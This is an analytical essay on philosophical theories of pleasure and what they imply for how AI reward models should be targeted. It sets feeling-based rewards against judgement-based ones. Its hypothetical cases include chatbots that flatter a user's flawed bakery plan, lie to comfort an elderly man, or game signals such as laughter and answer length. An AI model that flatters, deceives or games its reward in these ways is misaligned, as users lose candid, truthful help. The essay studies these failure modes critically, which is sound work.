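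Feldman gives a different answer in *Unconscious Pleasures and Pains* (2018), denying that the noise was unpleasant before the owner noticed it. According to Fanciullo's account of the argument, Feldman divides the episode into three phases. At first, the owner's ears register the whine, but he doesn't consciously experience it. As the compressor slows, the change catches his attention and he takes displeasure in the fading sound. Finally, the sound stops, and he may be pleased that it has gone. In all three phases, he is aware of any displeasure he has.

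Fanciullo objects that the refrigerator owner in Haybron's example notices the silence, not a fading whine. Feldman therefore has to explain why silence would bring relief if the noise had not been unpleasant. Fanciullo's own explanation distinguishes wanting something from being averse to its opposite. People feel delight when they get a meal they wanted, but relief when they discover that they haven't missed a flight. The owner is averse to the noise, so he is relieved to notice that it has gone. While absorbed in his work, he is only disposed to feel displeasure, just as someone with a large project due tomorrow can be under stress all afternoon without feeling bad at every moment.

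These answers have different implications for ratings. Suppose again that an app's layout makes everyone slightly tense without their noticing. If Heathwood is right, the tension may be unpleasant all along, and ratings that omit it contain elicitation error. If Feldman or Fanciullo is right, it isn't unpleasant until a user notices it. The ratings could then be accurate, although the layout would still make users more likely to feel bad later.

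### Amy and Twin Amy

Some feelings seem inseparable from their pleasantness or unpleasantness, a problem for attitude theories that Pallies calls the Togetherness challenge. Bramble can't imagine what would remain of euphoria if it were not a pleasure. Heathwood admits that it can seem incredible that the feeling of stepping on a tack is painful only because of our attitude towards it. In their usual form, attitude theories imply that any feeling, from an orgasm to the pain of a severe burn, could be pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. Some attitude theorists accept this. Richard Hall argued that an experience could feel just like an unpleasant pain without being unpleasant.

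In *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies and Dietz (2023) develop the challenge by asking whether favouring something has to feel like anything. In their example, Amy spends a wonderful day at an amusement park, riding rollercoasters, eating delicious food and joking with friends. Twin Amy does the same things, and her whole conscious experience is exactly like Amy's.

Suppose first that the attitude need not feel any particular way. It might be a disposition to try to continue what you are doing. Twin Amy could then lack this disposition, and her day would contain no pleasure. She could even be disposed to end every ride and conversation. Her day would then be miserable, even though it would feel to her exactly as Amy's day feels to Amy.

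The reverse would also be possible. Bob loses his job, walks home through freezing rain, breaks a toe and cries himself to sleep after his girlfriend leaves him. Twin Bob could have a day that felt exactly the same, including the self-belittling thoughts, but was extremely pleasant. Pallies and Dietz find this unintelligible.

An attitude theorist might reply that Twin Amy's dispositions would affect her thoughts, so she would be picturing herself back at home while Amy wondered which ride had the shortest queue. But identical experiences would still be possible, even if unlikely. Differences in taste don't help the attitude theorist much either. A person who loves beer and a person who hates it may have the same taste sensation, but the one who hates it probably also feels disgust, so their overall experiences differ. The same could be true of Heathwood and his mother.

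If favouring something always came with a characteristic feeling, Amy would have a feeling of attraction that a twin who favoured nothing would lack, so their experiences could not be identical. But attitude theorists could then no longer use the heterogeneity objection against felt-quality theorists, because a feeling of attraction common to rollercoasters, food and jokes is at least as hard to find as a common feeling of pleasure. Attitude theorists might reply that there are several feelings of attraction, which resemble one another only in how they dispose us to act, but felt-quality theorists could say the same about several feelings of pleasure.

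Pallies and Dietz also consider a compromise on which a feeling of attraction is enough for pleasure but not necessary. They then introduce Cara, who has a wonderful day without that feeling, and the same problem arises with Twin Cara.

The dilemma doesn't refute attitude theories, and Pallies and Dietz don't claim it does. Accepting a feeling of attraction seems the better choice. Attitude theorists would give up an objection that was inconclusive anyway, and they could still explain why pleasure and displeasure are opposites. Measurement would also be simpler, because pleasure would always make a difference to how an experience feels, whichever theory is true. If instead the attitude has no necessary feel, even a perfect record of how Amy's day felt would not show whether she enjoyed it.

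### A person's own attitude and an evaluator's judgement

The thumbs-up button below a chatbot's answer usually records something other than the desire that Heathwood's theory requires, although he compares that desire to a mental thumbs-up. Suppose Nadia is practising Italian with a chatbot, which corrects the same verb for the third time. She feels embarrassed and wants the feeling to stop. If Heathwood is right, that desire makes the feeling unpleasant. A week later she uses the verb correctly in a shop and is glad that the chatbot corrected her. Her teacher reads the conversation and also approves of the correction.

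Considered attitudes are those people hold after reflection and with the relevant facts. Nadia's later gladness and her teacher's approval are both of this kind, but neither makes the sting pleasant, because they come too late and are about the correction rather than the feeling.

| | Attitude that makes an experience pleasant | Considered attitude of an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Who has it | The person having the experience | Anyone, including someone whom the outcome doesn't affect |
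| When | During the experience | Usually afterwards, on reflection |
| What it is about | The experience | Anything, such as accuracy or safety |
| Why the person has it | In Heathwood's theory, for no further reason | Often for further reasons, such as that an answer is correct |

The comparison between attitude theories and reward models is still useful in some ways. Evaluators can favour both a proof and a poem without getting the same feeling from each, just as Amy can favour both a rollercoaster and a meal. Evaluators can also favour or disfavour an answer to different degrees, although the usual labels don't record the degree.

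The comparison fails because only the teacher's attitude can be mistaken. In Heathwood's theory, Nadia's aversion makes the sting unpleasant, so the aversion can't be mistaken about that, even if she later misreports it. Her teacher's approval doesn't make the correction accurate, since the teacher might have misremembered the verb. Giving evaluators more information and time can therefore improve their judgements, but later reflection by Nadia or anyone else can't change whether the sting was unpleasant when she felt it.

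An attitude theory of pleasure is therefore not, by itself, a reason to reward what evaluators approve of. A developer who accepted Heathwood's theory and wanted to promote pleasure would try to find out how users regard their experiences while having them.

Moving from pleasure to other things people favour requires a claim about value. Broi describes Shelly Kagan's argument that if pleasure is good only because people desire it, other things people desire should be good for the same reason. This would count Nadia's desire to speak good Italian as well as her desire for the sting to stop. But both desires are hers, and the argument gives her teacher's approval no weight of its own, though it may be evidence of what she wants.

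## Hybrid and representational theories of pleasure

Hybrid theories hold that the pleasantness of an experience depends on both how it feels and your attitude towards it. When you bite into a piece of chocolate, for example, you notice a sweet, creamy taste and want to be tasting it. The taste and the wanting both seem relevant to why the experience is pleasant, and they seem connected, since you want the taste because of how it feels.

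### Disposed to want a feeling

On the simplest hybrid theory, an experience is a pleasure if and only if it contains Bramble's distinctive pleasant feeling and the person also desires it in Heathwood's sense. This would explain why nobody is indifferent to their own pleasures, but its defenders would still have to find a feeling common to the pleasures of sunbathing and drinking beer.

Pallies, in *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, starts instead from the connection between feeling and desire. On the weak dispositional theory, an experience is pleasant for you if and only if it has a felt quality that robustly disposes you to desire experiences with that quality for their own sake when you become aware of having one. You can have a disposition that never shows itself, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Oliver Sacks's patient could therefore have enjoyed the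 smells around him before his injury without having any desire about them, as long as he would have wanted them if he had noticed them.

On this theory, people can also desire experiences that aren't pleasant. Smuts wanted the sadness of a crushing television drama, and would presumably want it again if he rewatched it. Pallies replies that Smuts is disposed to want this feeling only when he is watching a film and ready to appreciate it, so he isn't robustly disposed to want crushing sadness. But many ordinary pleasures also depend on circumstances. For example, few people want the taste of beer at breakfast. The theory therefore needs a way to decide how robust a disposition has to be.

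Two problems remain for the weak theory. Twin Amy could still have a day that felt exactly like Amy's without enjoying it, because she might lack the disposition to want it. Also, according to the theory, a massage is pleasant because you are disposed to want it, but you seem to want it because it is pleasant.

Pallies therefore considers a strong version, on which the connection is necessary. Anyone who has certain felt qualities must be disposed to desire them on becoming aware of them, and pleasures are the experiences with those qualities. This is also a felt-quality theory, but unlike Labukt's pluralism, it explains why some felt qualities count as pleasant and others don't. Qualities that feel nothing alike can all count as pleasant because of their necessary connection to desire.

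Many philosophers would object that a feeling and a desire are different things, and that one thing can't necessitate a distinct thing, a claim known as Hume's Dictum. Pallies describes two ways to respond. The necessitation theory rejects the dictum, at least for experiences. For example, feeling itchy tends to make people want to scratch, and this hardly seems an accident. The functionalist theory keeps the dictum but denies that the feeling and the disposition are distinct. Functionalists define mental states by what they do, so they can say that being disposed to want the chocolate feeling is part of having it. But then wanting chocolate because it is pleasant again looks circular.

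| Challenge | Weak theory | Functionalist theory | Necessitation theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasures don't seem to feel alike | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| Pleasure and displeasure are opposites | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| A feeling you are indifferent to doesn't seem to benefit you | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| We seem to want pleasures because they are pleasant | Faces | Faces | Avoids |
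| Desire and pleasure seem to come apart | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| Some feelings seem inseparable from their pleasantness | Faces | Avoids | Avoids |

The necessitation theory does best by this count, but it has problems that the count leaves out. It implies that nobody could notice a feeling of euphoria without being disposed to want it. An ascetic who doesn't want a warm bath he knows would be pleasant must have this disposition and suppress it. That may be true of most ascetics, but it is a strong claim about every possible creature, and the theory doesn't explain why it should hold.

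### Pleasantness as a way of sensing

Aydede (2014), in *How to Unify Theories of Sensory Pleasure*, suggests that the pleasantness of a sensation is like the speed of a dance. We can easily see that a fast tango and a fast waltz have something in common, but their speed isn't an extra step they share, and nobody can observe it without watching the dance. This is an adverbial theory, because pleasantness modifies how you taste a strawberry much as the adverb "fast" modifies how a couple dances. It would explain why people who try to attend to the pleasure of a strawberry end up attending to its taste.

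The analogy resembles Kagan's comparison of pleasantness to volume, but Aydede also explains what the modification is. The brain processes incoming sensory information in a way that biases the person towards getting more of it, prepares the body to act, marks the information as significant and changes later preferences. Aydede calls this processing "p-desiring". P-desiring resembles desire, which explains why attitude theories are attractive, but it isn't an attitude towards a sensation.

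Aydede thinks Heathwood's theory demands too much of anyone feeling pleasure. Wanting the taste you are experiencing to be occurring requires the ability to think about your own sensations, which infants and many animals presumably lack. A rat may want the cheese, but it is doubtful that it also wants the sensation of tasting it. Such a desire would also be satisfied as soon as it arose, so it is hard to see what use it would be. Heathwood's example of a miser who wants his car to be out in the rain, where it already is, shows that people can want what is already the case, but not that rats need such desires to enjoy cheese.

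Aydede's theory is incomplete because p-desiring is largely a placeholder for whatever neuroscientists discover. The theory is also limited to sensory pleasures, and it is less clear what is being modified when news delights someone.

### Pleasure as information about value

Some philosophers think that pleasures and pains represent things, accurately or inaccurately, as a thermometer reading represents a temperature. They developed this idea mainly for pain. David Bain, in *Evaluativist Accounts of Pain's Unpleasantness*, argues that a pain in your toe represents the toe as being in some condition, such as being damaged, and is unpleasant because it also represents that condition as bad for you. Brian Cutter and Michael Tye defend a similar view. Bain notes that they explain what a pain represents by what it tracks, which is roughly the condition that accompanies it when the body is working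 normally.

Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, extends this approach to all pleasure and displeasure. On his view, pleasure represents adaptive value. Things have adaptive value if they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, as food and the approval of others did, or if we have learned to associate them with such things. People can represent adaptive value without having the concept of it, just as they can see that one flock of birds is larger than another without counting. Carruthers mainly argues that pleasure guides learning and choice, and can do so successfully only because it carries information about what is good for the animal.

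In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers argues that to desire something is to represent it in a way that already includes pleasure, so we should explain desire in terms of pleasure, rather than pleasure in terms of desire as Heathwood does. Carruthers also disagrees with Moen's view that pleasure and displeasure are two directions on one scale, because the brain processes them in largely separate networks, though we can still weigh one against the other.

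The main rival to this account is imperativism, which Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward defend. On their view, pleasure is a kind of command, "more of me!", where "me" is the experience itself, and displeasure is the command "less of me!". A command can be unwise but not false, so if they are right, pleasures are never inaccurate. Carruthers objects that a gruesome accident attracts people's gaze, whereas a command to have less of the experience should make them look away. Imperativists might answer that curiosity outweighs the command. Carruthers's point about learning is a better argument, since it suggests that pleasure carries information whether or not it is also a command.

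### Gains, expectations and dopamine

Timothy Schroeder thinks pleasure represents a change for the better. His *Unexpected pleasure* (2008) describes the capacity to feel pleased and displeased as literally a sense, like sight or hearing, by which we perceive net change in the satisfaction of our intrinsic desires. These desires needn't be conscious wishes. According to *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024), Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly hold that to desire something is for the brain's reward-learning system to treat it as a reward.

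A change has to be measured from some starting point. In the book *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder uses the person's prior expectations, which makes pleasure resemble a quantity in theories of learning called reward-prediction error:

prediction error = value received − value expected

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × prediction error

Suppose you expect an apple from a new orchard to be worth 4 units, and it turns out to be worth 8. The prediction error is +4. With a learning rate of one half, you will expect 6 from the next apple. If every later apple is also worth 8, the error still halves each time, first to +2 and then to +1.

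In Carruthers's account, the pleasure of eating each apple corresponds to the 8, and the error is a separate signal that corrects the expectation. If pleasure represents the gain over expectation, as Schroeder proposes, each apple should be less pleasant than the one before, and an apple exactly as good as you expected shouldn't be pleasant. Yet a favourite breakfast can still be enjoyable after years, although people do tire of treats. The reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Schroeder doesn't discuss fully expected pleasures or pleasantly relaxed moods.

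An earlier version of the theory explains the breakfast example better. In *Pleasure, Displeasure, and Representation*, Schroeder (2001) suggests that the starting point is an average over the "not-too-recent, not-too-distant past". Breakfast after a hungry night could be a gain over that average even if you knew exactly what was coming.

For evidence from the brain, Schroeder cites dopamine cells in the midbrain, which respond when a reward is better than predicted. Schroeder thinks their signal normally causes pleasure when it reaches a part of the cingulate cortex near the front of the brain. But the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that dopamine cells also respond to novelty and uncertainty, and that about 14% of them fire in response to unpleasant stimuli such as pain, at least when the animal seems able to control them. The reviewer also finds little support for locating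 all pleasure in that one region. There is good evidence that prediction error plays a role in learning, but this doesn't show that pleasure represents it.

### Joy at false news

*Pain and Pleasure* (Aydede, 2023) describes a strawberry farmer who is tired of strawberries but delighted by the taste of one, because it means the crop is ready early. Aydede calls this a cognitive pleasure, since it comes from what the taste indicates rather than the taste itself. Suppose the farmer then receives an email from a supermarket agreeing to buy the whole crop at twice the usual price. She is overjoyed for an hour, until the supermarket explains that it wrote to the wrong farm.

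On a pure felt-quality theory, nothing was wrong with her pleasure. The hour felt just as good as it would have if the email had been for her. Her belief about the sale was false, and she could also have misreported her mood, perhaps by calling nervous excitement joy, but the feeling itself could not be true or false.

An attitude theorist would say that she was pleased about a sale that never happened. Her attitude was ill-informed, and she gave it up when she learned the truth, but she did have it, so the pleasure was real. Pallies's dispositional theories have a similar implication, because her elation would dispose her to want that elation, whatever had caused it.

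On a representational theory, the farmer's pleasure itself may have been inaccurate. This follows fairly clearly from Schroeder's version, on which her joy represented her desires as better satisfied than before, when they were not. Schroeder also treats the pleasure of imagining good things as a misrepresentation.

Carruthers's version is harder to apply. The farmer's joy represented the sale as valuable, and a sale at that price would have been valuable. If her joy represented only that, it accurately evaluated something that didn't happen, and only her belief was mistaken. If it also represented her situation as having improved, it was inaccurate. For Carruthers, a clearer example of inaccurate pleasure would be the pleasure of drinking a wine that tastes better because the drinker expects it to. The expectation increases the pleasure without improving the wine, so the pleasure presumably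 overstates the wine's value. A felt-quality theorist would say only that the drinker enjoys the wine more.

An inaccurate pleasure is still a pleasure, just as seeing a straight stick look bent in water is still a real experience. All three kinds of theory can therefore agree that the farmer spent a happy hour. Representational theorists may add that inaccurate pleasures are worth less, but this is a separate claim about value. It would also be odd to value accuracy in Carruthers's sense for its own sake, since a pleasure could correctly represent something as good for reproduction even if that thing does the person no good.

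Now suppose the supermarket had written only to ask about prices, and the farmer's AI assistant misread the email and told her she had a sale. If she gave the assistant a thumbs-up while she was happy about it, the label could accurately reflect how she felt. Asking her more carefully about her feelings would not reveal the mistake. The developer would need to know whether the supermarket had bought the strawberries.

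## Two targets for a reward model and the errors each predicts

The strawberry farmer's thumbs-up was a good label if the developer of her AI assistant wanted the reward to measure how she felt, but a bad one if the developer wanted to know what she would think of the assistant's work once she had the facts. The two targets need definitions exact enough to settle cases like hers.

Nobody seems to have published a derivation of reward-model errors from theories of pleasure, so the definitions and predictions here are new, although they are built mostly from existing ideas. The closest work is Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward*. Butlin lists ways in which people value things, such as choosing, desiring and taking pleasure in them, and asks which of these an AI system should learn. Butlin's test is whether a life that scored highly would be good for the person living it. The paper doesn't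 work out how a reward model trained on each kind of value would go wrong.

*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for people's well-being, points out that learning from preferences leaves open which preferences count, whose they are and over what period. A definition of either target must similarly specify whose state of mind counts, what that state is about, when it occurs and what the person knows at the time.

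### The feeling target

The feeling target is how good an outcome feels, over time, to everyone it affects. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains, Bentham's method is to find the intensity and duration of every pleasure and pain that an action would produce, in whatever life it occurs, and to choose the action with the greatest total:

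feeling target = sum, over people and moments, of (pleasantness × length of the moment)

Pleasantness is positive for pleasant moments, negative for unpleasant ones and zero for neutral ones. If the outcome is uncertain, each term is also multiplied by its probability. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes a 2004 method that multiplied intensity, duration and probability for each person. The survey adds that such a sum could be highest for an action that humiliates one person to amuse everyone else.

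Evaluating an experience by adding up its moments needs a justification, and Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, derive one from three axioms. First, adding a neutral stretch to an experience doesn't change its total value. Second, making a moment more pleasant never lowers the total. Third, replacing one part of an experience with a better part raises the total, whatever comes before or after it. They prove that these axioms hold if and only if the total is the sum over time of the momentary ratings, after the ratings are suitably rescaled. Rescaling may be necessary because a step from 8 to 9 could be worth more than a step from 2 to 3.

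The third axiom is the most doubtful. A strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, so its value seems to depend on what came before. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the tennis changes how the walk feels, and that the ratings of the walk already include this change. This answers the tennis example, but someone could still think a year that starts badly and ends well is better than the same moments in reverse order. The feeling target gives both years the same total. It also gives a pleasant hour next month as much weight as one today.

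Accepting this target doesn't require a felt-quality theory of pleasure, since attitude theorists such as Heathwood can add up the pleasantness of moments too.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) describes an early reward of this kind, in which language models were trained on about 23,000 pairs of written scenarios to score each scenario for pleasantness. The scores were meant to measure feeling, but the labels recorded people's judgements of which scenario in each pair was more pleasant.

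### The judgement target

The judgement target is how far evaluators favour an outcome, under stated conditions of information and reflection:

judgement target = combined strength of the evaluators' favour, given the stated information and time to reflect

This is a template that produces no score until the developer names the evaluators, the conditions and a rule for combining the evaluators' views. The evaluators of medical advice could be the patient a year later or three doctors with access to the patient's records, and they might disagree.

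The condition about information matters because someone with mistaken beliefs can favour the option that will harm her, even if she cares only about her own interests, as Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. Some philosophers therefore identify a person's welfare with the satisfaction of informed preferences. The judgement target is broader, since the evaluators need not be the people the outcome affects.

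| | Feeling target | Judgement target |
|---|---|---|
| Whose state counts | Everyone the outcome affects, including people who never use the system | The evaluators the developer names, who may not include the user |
| What the state is about | The person's experience at that moment | The outcome, including things nobody feels, such as accuracy |
| When it counts | At every moment the outcome affects | When the evaluator has finished reflecting |
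| With what information | Any or none, so joy at false news counts in full | Whatever the stated conditions require |

### Evidence or verdict

A developer can care about a thumbs-up for its own sake or treat it as evidence of something else. Welfare economists face the same choice about preferences. According to *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, some of them think that welfare consists in satisfying people's preferences, while others, including Hausman and McPherson, treat preferences only as evidence of welfare. In an online forum, paul dfr applies the distinction to reward signals and suggests that an agent that treats its reward as fallible evidence has a reason to avoid irreversible actions.

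The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed a test for comparing pleasures that allows both readings. In *Utilitarianism*, he wanted to explain how one pleasure could be more valuable than another without there being more of it. He proposed asking people who have experienced both and can enjoy both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, leaving aside any sense of duty, it is the more desirable pleasure. If they wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, it is superior in quality. When these competent judges disagree, the majority decides.

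Mill calls the judges' decision final, so it sounds like a verdict. But he also requires the judges to be competent, which suggests there is something for them to get right. The ambiguity has divided his readers. According to Brännmark's *Pleasure, Preference, and Happiness*, many readers have thought that Mill either abandons the view that happiness is pleasure or merely observes which activities provide the most of it. Mill's test resembles a judgement target if the judges' preference is a verdict, but the target is feeling if their preference is evidence of how much pleasure there is.

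The judges' preferences are less reliable evidence of quantity than Mill supposed. He thought there was "no other tribunal" than people who had felt both pains to decide which was sharper. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. They also held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the temperature rose to 15°C, which still hurt. Half of them had the longer trial first. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one.

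These people had experienced both trials within the previous half hour, and most of them picked the one with more pain. Many had also recorded their pain on a meter throughout, so the researchers could compare their choices with the readings. The participants' mistake seems to come from memory rather than from their values, because people who compare descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side nearly always choose the short one.

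People who give up intellectual pleasures for idleness pose a different problem for Mill. He thinks they have usually lost the capacity for the higher pleasures, so they no longer count as competent judges. That may be true of some of them, but if preferring idleness is itself the sign of lost capacity, nobody who prefers it could ever count as a competent judge.

The annotators who label a chatbot's answers rarely meet Mill's conditions, since someone comparing two pieces of career advice has usually lived with the results of neither. Developers must have some other reason for relying on them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three:

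- Extension: annotators apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to consider. If the designers disagree with a label, they can simply overrule it.
- Evidence: annotators help the designers find out about something, such as whether an answer is true or what a community finds offensive.
- Authority: annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature".

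The developer's choice affects which annotators to recruit and what to do when they disagree. The InstructGPT team wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening makes sense if annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgement, but not if the panel's own judgement is the authority, because removing dissenters makes the panel unrepresentative. Similarly, agreement is a good sign when annotators are checking a drug dosage, but there is no reason to expect it when they represent a divided public.

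If the target is a feeling, labels can only be evidence of it, because a panel's vote that your bath was pleasant doesn't make it pleasant. If the target is a judgement, the role of labels depends on whose judgement the developer has chosen. When it is the designers' judgement, an annotator's label is evidence of what the designers would say. When it is a representative panel's, the panel's label can be the target itself, but only if the members labelled the answer under the stated conditions. For example, if those conditions include an hour with the facts, a label given after thirty seconds is only evidence of what the members would think after that hour.

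Annotators often can't tell which of these jobs they have. The InstructGPT instructions were to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that annotators could take this to mean applying company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. Some may also have favoured the answer that was nicer to read. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly criticises the usual method for treating a deep moral commitment and a surface preference alike.

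A developer who treats labels as evidence can still be wrong about what they are evidence of. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people's choices depend more on how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. Suppose two clips show a car covering the same distance, but one ends on an open road and the other a metre from a wall. The total reward in the two clips could be equal, yet nearly everyone would prefer the first because of what happens next. A label that seems to describe how an episode felt may therefore also reflect what the labeller expects to happen afterwards.

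Developers can influence what annotators report. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught one group to choose by the sum of rewards and another by the shortfall from the best decisions. Each group's choices then fitted its rule better than an untaught group's did. The rewards learned from the shortfall group's choices also led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the untaught group's. Teaching people to choose by the sum worked less well, which suggests that training annotators to add up feelings may be difficult.

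### Flattery about a business plan

An invented case shows how the two targets can agree with each other and disagree with the labels. Priya asks a chatbot about her plan to open a bakery. The rent is too high for the number of customers she expects. A flattering answer feels +6 on the day, and then −2 on each of the next five days as the problem becomes apparent. A candid answer feels −2 on the day, and then +1 on each of the next five days while she works on a better plan. Nobody else is affected. Her running totals are:

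| Answer | Same day | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | +6 | +4 | +2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Candour | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

If Priya chooses between the answers immediately, she will probably choose the flattering one. The candid answer scores 7 points higher on the full feeling target. It should also score higher on a judgement target that requires the evaluator to know about the rent, whether the evaluator is Priya a week later or an accountant who reads the plan that morning.

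The on-the-spot choice is therefore an elicitation error for both targets. A reward model could predict such choices perfectly and still train the chatbot to flatter. But this failure is no reason to prefer judgement to feeling, because a developer who measured Priya's feelings over the whole period would also have rewarded candour.

The result depends on giving later days their full weight. If each day counted for 20% less than the day before, candour would only just win, and with a slightly steeper discount flattery would win. Kahneman and colleagues reject discounting here. The amount of pleasure in a week is the same whichever day it is viewed from, even though a person making a decision may care more about today than about Friday.

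Waiting until the end of the week to ask Priya how the experience felt overall might not help. Kahneman and colleagues found that people's ratings of a past episode roughly follow the average of its most intense moment and its end, and depend little on how long it lasted. By that rule, Priya would remember the flattery as (6 − 2)/2 = +2 and the candour as (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5, and would still rate the flattery higher. We shouldn't put much weight on this calculation, since the experiments used short episodes that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout. But it suggests that a late label can be as wrong about total feeling as an early one. Asking Priya which advice was better, now that she knows about the rent, is a separate question, and she would probably answer it differently.

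### A falsehood nobody discovers

Edwin is ninety and founded a village school in his thirties. He asks a chatbot whether the school is still open. It closed last year. If the chatbot tells him that the school is thriving, he will never find out otherwise, and his feelings about the school for the rest of his life will total +5. If it tells him the truth, they will total −5. The answer affects nobody else.

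On the feeling target, the falsehood scores 10 points higher, and measuring Edwin's feelings more often or more accurately would only confirm this. Evaluators who know that the school has closed may favour the truth, because they think he is entitled to it or that it is bad to be deceived about your life's work. Others may prefer the chatbot to be kind. The judgement target lets the falseness of an answer count against it, but doesn't guarantee honesty.

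A developer would have trouble getting Edwin's informed judgement of the falsehood, because telling him the facts would destroy the comfort. The developer could ask him in advance whether he would want to hear bad news about things he cares about. His answer would be a prediction about a situation he isn't in, but it seems better than a rating he gives while deceived.

This result also depends on the certainty that Edwin will never find out. Suppose that discovering the deception would cost him 40 points. If the probability of discovery is p, the falsehood is worth 5 − 40p, which falls below −5 once p exceeds one in four. A real chatbot that lied to comfort people would sometimes be found out, and people might then stop trusting its good news. In practice, the feeling target will often favour honesty, but only because lies tend to turn out badly.

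This case separates the two targets, but not the felt-quality and attitude theories of pleasure. If Edwin wants the warm feeling while he is having it, Heathwood's attitude theory also counts it as a pleasure. Oesterheld's *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* distinguishes how far a person's preferences are fulfilled from how far the person believes they are, which lets us make a similar point with numbers. Suppose all Edwin wants is for the school to be open, worth 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. After the chatbot's lie, he is 95% sure that it is open. His preference is fulfilled to degree 0, but his well-being is 0.95 if we equate happiness with believing that one's preferences are fulfilled.

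Telling Edwin that the school has closed would lower the 0.95 to 0 and leave the fulfilment of his preference at 0, since it wouldn't reopen the school. So counting preferences about the world isn't enough to favour honesty. Edwin, or whoever judges on his behalf, must also care about his knowing the truth. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies a lifetime of simulated experiences, raises on a larger scale the question of whether people should care about this.

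### Errors to expect from rewarding feeling

A developer who adopts the feeling target should expect four kinds of error:

1. The system learns to produce outward signs of good feeling without the feeling.
2. Measurements at the wrong times misstate the total.
3. The reward omits whatever never reaches anyone's experience.
4. People use rating scales differently, so some people's feelings get too much weight.

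No instrument measures pleasantness directly, so the developer must rely on signs such as smiles, tone of voice or what people say about their mood. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that these signs correlate imperfectly, but think that what they have in common is good enough for measuring feeling. This is reasonable for an observer who doesn't try to change the feelings, but training favours anything that increases the sign. If a chatbot is rewarded whenever a user types "haha", it could learn to tell better jokes or to tell jokes constantly to users who laugh out of politeness. In the second case, training would weaken the correlation between laughter and amusement.

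Immediate ratings miss later effects. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) finds this fault in current training methods. In Priya's case, a developer who stopped measuring after the second day would still prefer flattery. Ratings of a whole episode avoid this problem but require people to remember their feelings and combine them. Kahneman and Riis argue in *Living, and thinking about it* that both steps are prone to error.

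Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment that shows what training on such ratings might do. Doctors performed colonoscopies on 682 patients, and for half of them left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing the examination. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before, and the group that had it rated the whole procedure more favorably. The researchers hoped that better memories would make patients more willing to return, which may well be worth a minute's discomfort. But a system that received these ratings as its reward would learn to add discomfort, so long as it was milder than what came before. A customer-service chatbot could similarly learn to end a tedious forty-minute conversation with a friendly goodbye.

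Edwin's school is an example of something that never reaches experience. Others are a leak of private data that harms nobody noticeably, or a biased reference that keeps an applicant from getting a job she never hears about. The lost job would presumably affect how her life feels, so a complete feeling target would include it, although she could not report it in any rating. An undetected leak might not affect anyone's feelings. If it matters anyway, leaving it out is a target error, though someone who thinks that only feelings matter will deny that there is any error.

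*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the problem of scales is an old objection to measuring well-being by pleasure. Training on the sum of Ana's and Ben's film ratings, for example, would mostly serve Ben, who uses more of the scale. Kahneman and colleagues are fairly optimistic about comparing people. They point out that "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" gives everyone the same zero, much as "neither hot nor cold" does for temperature. They also report a correlation of 0.67 between colonoscopy patients' ratings of their discomfort and their doctors' ratings of it. But a painful examination produces signs that the doctors could see. There is less reason to expect such agreement about how a paragraph of text made someone feel.

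A person's own scale can also change. Adding up someone's ratings over a year assumes that a 7 in December means what it meant in January. But a user who has got used to good service might give a 7 to an answer she would once have given a 9, and the ratings alone don't show whether the answer now pleases her less or she now rates more strictly.

### Errors to expect from rewarding judgement

The judgement target has a different list, although a developer who measures feelings by asking people about them may meet some of these errors as well:

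1. The evaluator has no attitude for the label to report.
2. The evaluator makes up an attitude on the spot, so it depends on how the developer asks.
3. The evaluator lacks relevant information.
4. The system being judged changes the evaluator's attitude.

Labelling software usually requires people to choose between two answers, even when they have no preference. Random choices would do little harm, because the reward model would learn to give the two answers equal scores. But people with no preference may fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer answer. The reward model will then score longer answers higher, just as it would if these people had thought carefully and preferred them.

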